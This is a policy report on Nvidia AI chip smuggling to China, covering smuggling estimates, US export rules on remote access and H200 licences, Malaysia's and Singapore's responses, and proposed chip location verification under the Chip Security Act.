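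The newest full estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, so one B200 counts for more than one H100.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. The first starts with the publicly alleged diversions, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the assumed detection rate. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total is 520,000 at Epoch AI's middle detection rate of 25%, but 1.3 million at 10% and about 160,000 at 80%. The 25% rate is based partly on studies of tax evasion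 and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

Epoch AI also made an estimate from the Chinese market. It multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gives about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent because some of the same deals appear in both.

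Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for about 90% of the alleged diversions. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from missing chips. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. The Earthmade case came to light after the study and would change its results little, since $300 million is about 12,000 H100s at $25,000 a chip, the value Epoch AI uses in some of its other cases.

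Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of the computing power China had bought legally or made itself, which implies that China had roughly 1.2 million from those sources. It estimates that 660,000 equal about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million.

| Smuggled by the end of 2025, H100-equivalents | Share of China's computing power | Share of the world's |
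|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 19% | 1.3% |
| 660,000 (median) | 35% | 3% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 57% | 7% |

Most AI chips ever made are recent enough to still be in use, so the last column also roughly shows the share of total output that was smuggled. The median is close to CNAS's 2023 best case for smugglers. For 2024 alone, CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided 10% of the computing power China acquired for training models, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's study found a higher share both because it used a different method and because smuggling grew in 2025, when the US government briefly banned the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China.

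Both sides of the argument about whether the controls work can cite these numbers. Smuggling may have raised China's computing power by about half, which would be a large leak. But even with the smuggled chips, China had only about 8% of the world's AI computing power, and it would probably have more if it could buy freely. The estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The inspectors

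BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for work ranging from machine tools to missile parts, and only about $55 million a year went to enforcement. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the following year, and CNAS supported the request. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made some $140 million in three reported cases. The servers allegedly sent to China through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025 were worth more than two and a half times BIS's annual budget.

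The US Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees in 2024. In 2023 it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Inspections there also need the host country's cooperation. Singaporean police, for example, took part in the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed.

More officers would let BIS inspect more sites, but the Company-1 visit shows that scheduled inspections based on reading stickers add little. CNAS proposed measures that would give the bureau information without relying on the buyer. Exporters would have to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the country, moves between countries or changes owner. BIS could then see that a company with little data-centre space had bought thousands of servers. CNAS also proposed software that checks a chip's location and rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a Securities and Exchange Commission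 scheme.

Whistleblower rewards seem especially promising because these smuggling schemes need many people. Sun wanted about 100 workers to stage one audit, and any of them could have reported it. The SEC's program gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalty. CNAS thought several of the 2024 cases could support a $200 million fine, from which an informant would receive at least $20 million at those rates. That would be a strong incentive for a warehouse worker, though one in Southeast Asia would first have to hear of the program and trust a foreign government to pay.

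### What Nvidia knew

Oil insurers had power over shipowners but seldom saw the price of a cargo. Nvidia and the server makers are better placed to enforce the restrictions, since they know who orders what and can refuse to sell. But they earn money from every sale, including sales to smugglers, and past penalties were small. Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegal exports to Iran through Dubai and paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements.

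Under American export rules, a seller can "know" of a violation without being certain of it, if it is aware of a high probability and avoids finding out. On 17 November 2026, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate Nvidia. Their letter asked whether Nvidia kept selling after it had evidence of smuggling, or had "deliberately blinded itself", according to ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

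Megaspeed is the most important test case. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The public record does not show whether Nvidia had its own warning signs before the request. If it had none, it responded quickly. In December 2026 prosecutors said that a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, had helped to finance and coordinate shipments tied to Megaspeed (International Business Times' *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed Puts U.S. Export Controls Under New* (2026)).

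Nvidia's public statements have also drawn criticism. In December 2025, the month of the hair-dryer recording, it called reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched", as Gizmodo noted. By October 2026 American officials were reportedly pointing to gaps in its due diligence (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*). The run of prosecutions, the letter's main evidence, shows that Nvidia should have expected smuggling, but not that it knew about a particular customer.

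Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including an alleged relationship with Megaspeed's Alice Huang, and returned on 23 November. According to EconoTimes, Congress scheduled Jensen Huang for a House session on 1 December and a Senate hearing on export controls on 3 December. House Republicans said their session would address his role in "a potential breach of our national security". In November, ChinaTechNews cited an unnamed source who said that no current national security investigation targeted Nvidia itself.

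On the day of the letter, Nvidia's board announced a committee on national security and export controls. On 30 November the company said it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board. Reporting directly to the board might have helped Super Micro's compliance staff when sales managers lifted their holds. But Liaw, who allegedly led the scheme, was on Super Micro's board from December 2023, so a compliance officer also needs the power to stop shipments.

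## China's legal routes to computing power

Estimates of chip smuggling leave out the computing power that Chinese companies obtain openly. These companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, buy some Nvidia chips under American licences, and use chips designed in China. Until November 2026 the United States did little to stop the renting.

### Renting chips abroad

A company can rent computing power without handling a chip. Its engineers in Beijing, for example, can send programs and data to a data centre in Malaysia, where the chips train a model, and then download the result. BIS long treated this as a service rather than an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing fell outside the export rules.

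Buying chips abroad was harder for Chinese companies. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, therefore could not freely buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Singaporean cloud company could buy them and rent them to ByteDance.

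According to The Decoder, investors including a Singaporean venture capital firm set up Aolani Cloud in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and it has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report of a much larger plan for about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia, with some 36,000 B200 chips. ByteDance wanted them for research outside China and for its customers around the world. It was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

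European companies also rent computing power to Chinese customers. The *Financial Times* found that the British cloud company Nscale had about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese firms, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent plans to use about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at Nscale's site in Indonesia. The deals are at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), so some of this capacity may never be used.

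These deals are far above the limit of 12 million TPP that BIS set in November. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 2,250 × 8, or 36,000. The table uses the same speed for the GB300, which is faster.

| Tenant and site | Chips | Multiple of the 12 million TPP limit |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia (Aolani) | about 36,000 | 108 |
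| ByteDance, Indonesia (under consideration) | over 7,000 | 21 |
| Tencent, Indonesia (Nscale) | about 6,000 | at least 18 |

The Malaysian order alone equals about 82,000 H100s, an eighth of the median estimate for all the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

Nvidia told the *Journal* that the export rules allowed such clouds "by design", and Aolani said its customers had no ownership of the chips. But Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware when it planned to add more than $2.5 billion, and Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear who would pay. If a tenant advances most of the money, the provider legally owns the chips, but the tenant bears much of the cost and risk.

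In one respect, renting is better for Washington than smuggling, because a provider in Malaysia can cut off a tenant within minutes, while a smuggled server in Shanghai can keep running for years.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its position with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is now the official American term for AI.) The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group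 D:5. That group consists of the countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million TPP. Ninety-five servers with eight H100s each (760 chips) would just reach it, as would about 333 B200s, which would fill fewer than five of the 72-chip racks that Aolani planned to install.

A customer below the threshold can still train a capable model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP, and used about 2.8 million chip-hours. The same run would take about five months on 760 chips. However, the limit prevents a Chinese company from renting, in one place, the tens of thousands of chips needed to train the largest models.

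BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centres", so providers cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company that rented 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres would stay below the limit at every site. It could not easily train one large model on the 7,000 chips, because chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. But it could run finished models on them for its customers, since each site can answer requests independently.

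The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Tencent, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original export.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This is a large exception for ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations. A tenant could rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos, then move half of them to training a chatbot without signing a new contract. The provider would then need a licence but might not notice the change.

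Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat matters less to a provider that has bought all the chips it needs than to one that is still growing. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may allow some rentals to continue. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

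A second part of the rule, aimed at diversion, now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are excluded if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exclusion does not cover remote access, so the American company would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance.

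BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as restrictions on their exports to the United States, tighter licensing of chips, and a lower status in the American export control system. Foreign companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List.

### Finding out who the customer is

The cloud provider has to find out where its customer's ultimate parent is based. If a company registered in Singapore eight months ago asks to rent 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million TPP, its address doesn't show where that parent is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, which deals with chip sales, advises exporters to identify the ultimate parent and its headquarters before shipment, and a cloud provider can do the same before it activates an account. It would look up the shareholders in Singapore's company register, then their owners, and so on up to the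 ultimate parent. If the chain leads to the Cayman Islands, where the public cannot see who owns a company, the provider has to ask the customer for documents and refuse service if it gets none.

Customer documents have the same weakness as the attestations in the oil trade, but a cloud provider can check them better than a shipowner can. It can see which bank account the payments come from and who guarantees the lease. It can ask why an eight-month-old company needs $40 million of hardware. It can also see where users log in from, though they can hide their location by connecting through a server in a third country.

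The provider also operates the machines, so it can keep records of their power and network use. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once for weeks, whereas demand for recommendations or a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. These records would therefore help the provider notice, without reading a customer's data, that a customer running a recommender had switched to training. They would not identify the customer, and a careful customer could hide training by mixing it with recommendation work.

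A reseller makes this harder. If the Singaporean company rents the chips on to a second firm, which serves a laboratory in Shenzhen, the provider's own customer really is Singaporean. The rule covers "indirect" access for this reason, but the provider would have to know its customer's customers. It has little commercial reason to ask, since it earns rent from all of them. Its main reason to ask is the legal risk, because deliberate ignorance is no defence under American export rules.

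### Singapore, Malaysia and the data-centre industry

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They also said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' export controls.

Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see which law would let him investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, if it had bought chips for its own data centres (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Malaysia was investigating the unit within a week, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply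 with US AI chip rules* (2026). The United States put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List that month, and Malaysia then ordered all 117 of its approved data-centre projects not to do business with them.

Johari told parliament on 1 December that officials had no records of who was importing the chips. He asked, "How do they expect us to enforce", and proposed that Washington supply a list of importers (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). BIS should soon be able to compile much of that list, because applicants for the new licences must name the recipient and exporters must report sales to American-owned companies. Johari is also considering a law requiring data centres to disclose their operators, locations and number of GPUs.

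Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia will accept American conditions on chips that American companies make there, but will not stop Chinese companies from investing and making chips for their own market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

Three days before BIS released the rule, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres were on hold, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The banks were therefore responding to the Megaspeed scandal and to expected controls. By 25 November the rental price of Nvidia's B300 had fallen and Asian data centres were looking for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If providers had expected to get licences easily, they would have had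 little reason to look elsewhere so soon. This is early evidence that the rule is discouraging rentals to China, though nobody has yet tested the rule in a dispute.

### Licensed sales of the H200

The Trump administration has tightened control over rentals but allowed some direct sales. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change mainly affects Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory. Sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and the White House announced that the government would take 25%.

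The economic case for a charge is that it leaves smugglers less to earn than a ban does. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If the same server costs $300,000 abroad, a smuggler can earn up to $600,000 on it, before paying for front companies and transport. If Chinese buyers could get as many licensed servers as they wanted with a 25% charge, they would pay $375,000 for each. They would not pay a smuggler more than that, so he could earn at most $75,000, and many schemes would not be worth the risk of prison. The United States would also collect $75,000 on each licensed server.

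The argument depends on buyers being able to get enough licensed servers, and in 2026 they could not. The street price tripled in the year sales became legal. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are still banned and cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million), so the licences did not reduce smugglers' profits on them.

Opponents object that licensed chips also add to China's computing power. By May, the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, each understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If all ten received the full amount, China would get a million H200s, about 1.5 times the median estimate of all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Even if licensing ended smuggling completely, China would probably have more chips than before. The Institute for Progress,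 a Washington think tank, estimated that without any exports the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026's production as China. Unrestricted H200 sales could reduce that to 1.2 times, but the licences allow far fewer chips.

So far the objection has mattered less than expected, because China has kept most of the chips out:

| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| American allowance, if all ten companies have 100,000 | up to 1,000,000 |
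| Stored in Hong Kong in early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Total that Chinese officials might approve, as reported in July | under 200,000 |
| Received in the mainland by each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Most of the 600,000 chips must therefore have reached Hong Kong in under four months. They are waiting there because Beijing does not want to depend on American technology. It told companies that they could have limited numbers for training models but should run the models on Chinese processors. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*), and small quantities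 have also entered through intermediaries.

If Beijing lifts its restriction, the chips held in Hong Kong could add almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through the end of 2025. American officials have much less control over the Hong Kong chips than over rented ones, since Hong Kong is part of China.

Chinese companies can also buy weaker Nvidia chips that comply with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

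The effectiveness of a licence depends on how well officials check the buyer. The *New York Times* reported in November that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a company whose office near Beijing appeared to be vacant. Its owners had links to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund on the Entity List, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). This does not prove that New Matrix meant to misuse the chips, but a visit to the office and a search of Chinese company records should have raised questions before the approval.

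BIS also requires the Chinese recipients of licensed chips to vet their customers, so that banned companies and foreign militaries cannot use the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026)). A Chinese cloud company therefore has to keep out the Chinese military, and BIS would find it very hard to check from Washington whether it did.

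### Chips designed in China

Chinese suppliers held 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, according to Mills, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Huawei, with its Ascend chips, is the best known of these suppliers.

Output is much less certain than market share. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while some industry analysts' estimates were several times higher. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's TPP, so 600,000 would equal roughly 480,000 H100s. Even if Huawei met this target, a year's production would provide less computing power than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

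Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they make fewer working chips from each silicon wafer. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor, also limits production. The United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024.

Some Chinese designers have had chips made in Taiwan. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after investigators found a chip matching one of Sophgo's orders in a Huawei processor. Foreign factories must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule gives designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

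Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that broad controls push other countries to build their own chips and deprive American companies of revenue that pays for research. The change in market share seems to support his argument. Chinese companies that could once buy Nvidia's best products now have to work with Huawei, and their orders pay for Huawei's next chip.

Chinese suppliers' market share can rise without their making more chips. Suppose that they sell 50,000 chips a year and Nvidia sells 950,000, which gives the Chinese suppliers 5% of the market. If export controls cut Nvidia's sales to 70,000, the Chinese share rises to 42% even though Chinese suppliers still sell 50,000 chips. Chinese output has in fact grown, but market share is not a measure of how much of that growth the controls caused. China was also subsidising its chip industry well before October 2022.

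Chip prices suggest that Chinese chips are still poor substitutes for Nvidia's. Buyers would not pay $900,000 for an H200 server, or $3 million for one with Blackwell chips, if they could get enough equally useful Huawei servers.

American policy also has opposing effects on Chinese chipmakers. The ban on Nvidia's best chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while the controls on manufacturing equipment limit how many Chinese factories can make. If the equipment controls work, the extra demand will mostly raise prices for some years. If China gets around them or develops its own machines, the ban will have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market to grow in.

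The H200 gives some evidence of what would happen if Washington allowed more chip sales. It was better than any chip Chinese companies could buy at home, but Beijing held back most shipments to protect domestic suppliers. This weakens the argument that American sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia. Huang's supporters could reply that Beijing distrusts American suppliers because Washington cut off chip sales in 2022, and nobody can know what Beijing would have done otherwise.

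The limits on renting are likely to further increase demand for Chinese chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, four people told Reuters (AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026)). How much computing power the money buys depends on what Chinese factories can deliver next year. If they are already selling everything they can make, the first effect will be higher prices and longer waits for smaller Chinese customers.

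## Checking and supporting chips after they are sold

Licences and customer checks mostly apply before chips are sold. Once a server reaches a warehouse in Malaysia, American officials may not know where it goes next. In the oil trade, analysts can follow a tanker by its AIS signal, and coalition insurers can refuse the P&I cover that most ports require. Chips have a close equivalent of AIS, and Nvidia has built part of it. The chip business has nothing like P&I insurance, although AI servers need some services after they are sold.

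### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

Each Nvidia AI chip from the H100 onward contains its own secret cryptographic key. The chip can use this key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

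Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows at most 100 km:

maximum distance = 100 km × reply time in milliseconds

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore. If an owner says a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and it replies in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of Singapore and so cannot be in China.

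| Place | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms |
| Southern tip of Hainan, China | 1,980 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

Real replies take longer because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A chip in Bangkok might take 30 milliseconds to answer the Singapore landmark, but a chip in Shenzhen could take just as long, so Thailand needs its own landmark. With several landmarks, a verifier can look for the area where the distance limits overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method that estimates the most likely location from past delays. According to the paper, these network methods are insufficient on their own.

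The method works best where the permitted country is far from China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip just across the border could reply to a landmark in Hanoi in 1.4 milliseconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's precision as relatively low. Low precision matters little for Malaysia and Singapore, which are far from China and appear most often in the smuggling cases.

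The system would be cheap to build and run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The top of that range is about the street price of 14 H200 servers in China. A rudimentary prototype already works on the H100.

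### How an owner could cheat

A quick reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because an owner can delay a signal by sending it along a longer route. A rule therefore has to treat a chip as missing until it replies quickly enough.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could also shorten the delay by using private fibre. This would deceive a verifier who expects every signal from Shenzhen to take as long as ordinary internet traffic, but the reply would still take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a chain of radio links could in theory cut the reply time to about 17 milliseconds from Shenzhen, or 13 from Hainan. A verifier in Singapore who accepts only replies faster than about 13 milliseconds would be safe against both methods.

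The time a chip takes to sign the number also affects the calculated distance. If the verifier subtracts 10 milliseconds for signing and the chip needs only 2, the calculated distance is 800 km too short. The verifier should therefore subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign.

A smuggler who moves a chip to Shenzhen gains nothing by leaving a computer in Johor to forward the challenge, because the reply would arrive too late. But if the smuggler can copy the chip's key, the computer can sign the challenge itself and reply in time, so the method depends on keeping the key secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that controls what an AI chip may do. It argues that location checks don't need the full system, but that better physical protection of the key would make them much more trustworthy than they are on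 existing chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (May 2026) looks at identifying a chip by the traits of its hardware, which could help if someone copies the key.

Since every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to extract each key separately. At October prices in China, smuggling could earn up to $75,000 per H200. Extraction would have to cost less than that and leave the chip working. An attack that takes a specialist laboratory a week per chip might therefore be unprofitable even if it works.

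The landmarks are another weak point, because a smuggler who controls one can report any delay. A smuggler might also remove the check by installing an older version of the firmware. H100s appear to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* considers it probably too weak and says new chips could be needed. It expects the method to take two to four years to put in place, whereas Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is enough. The shorter estimate is plausible if the system only has to catch careless smugglers, and the longer one if it has to withstand a government.

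Even a perfect check shows only where a chip is. A chip in Johor that trains a model for ByteDance would pass every time, so the check does nothing to enforce the limits on remote access.

### A chip that stays offline

A chip that is not connected to the internet cannot respond to a landmark server's location check. A tanker crew can also switch off the ship's AIS tracking signal, but the ship eventually has to arrive at a port with its oil, while a smuggled server can stay on a private network in China for its whole working life.

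Location checks work mainly against buyers. If BIS kept a register of which company owned each chip, it would notice when one company's chips stopped responding and could block the next sale to that company. The company at the centre of the Super Micro case kept buying servers for two years. If the seller had required a signed response from each chip within two months, it would probably have stopped selling long before the end, because dummy servers like those that passed the audit cannot sign a challenge. But the deadline would have passed too late to prevent the rush of shipments in spring 2025.

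Some chips may fail to check in for ordinary reasons, such as being on a ship, in storage or on a bank's isolated network. BIS would need a deadline for installing new chips and another way to check chips on isolated networks.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips. BIS would name a serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to the nearest American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace failed chips, and BIS could lend a substitute. At Megaspeed, where about 37% of the imported chips were missing, ten random requests would have had a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.63¹⁰).

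The deadline leaves enough time for a courier to fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore, which takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald recommend requiring delivery by an established shipping company, whose records would help show where the parcel was sent from. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a copied serial number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

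### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has developed a service, now generally available as Fleet Intelligence, that customers install to monitor their chips. According to LexisNexis, an Nvidia official said the service would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as well as other internet services can. Nvidia says that a small program on each server reports on the chips' condition, and that the company checks cryptographically that their firmware is genuine.

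Nvidia first offered the software as an option. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this might limit its use against smugglers, who would not install it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software can track processors for US government audits.

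The new condition would cover companies like Megaspeed but not a front company in Florida that buys from an American dealer. Nvidia also has to act when a customer's chips disappear from the system, but it earns money from that customer's next order. A report that goes only to Nvidia is therefore weaker than one that also goes to BIS.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on chips after they are sold. The version that Rep. Huizenga's office published as *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips have location verification before they are exported. By July 2025, a House Rules Committee draft had extended the deadline to one year.

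The requirement also became looser. A June 2026 amendment on the House Rules Committee's website requires a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The mechanism need not be in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way to comply. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods.

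Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. The Super Micro audit showed that this objection is sound. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the draft also allows companies' own attestations. If BIS accepted those in the rule it writes, a smuggler could comply by signing a false statement, as oil traders did under the price cap. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, sees the choice of methods as an advantage because on-site audits can cover chips that customers keep offline.

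The Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last they needed.

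House Republicans published the text of the defence bill on 8 December. The bill caps sales of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume sold to American users and tells the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most advanced chips, according to РИА Новости's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). Congress still has to pass it. If the Chip Security Act becomes law this month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose its checks. They would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so they would not cover chips already in China.

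### The objections from Nvidia and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. According to Newsroom America's account of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. Independent experts had already told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was in Nvidia's chips. A working prototype and a commercial product that estimates location both exist, so "infeasible" is hard to defend, but "untested" is still fair because the system has to resist deliberate cheating.

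Nvidia also objects on security grounds, saying its chips should have no back doors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly states it should not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area). A chip can sign a random number without accepting commands from anyone. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft requires the Commerce Secretary to ensure the mechanisms create no exploitable weaknesses, and postpones more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

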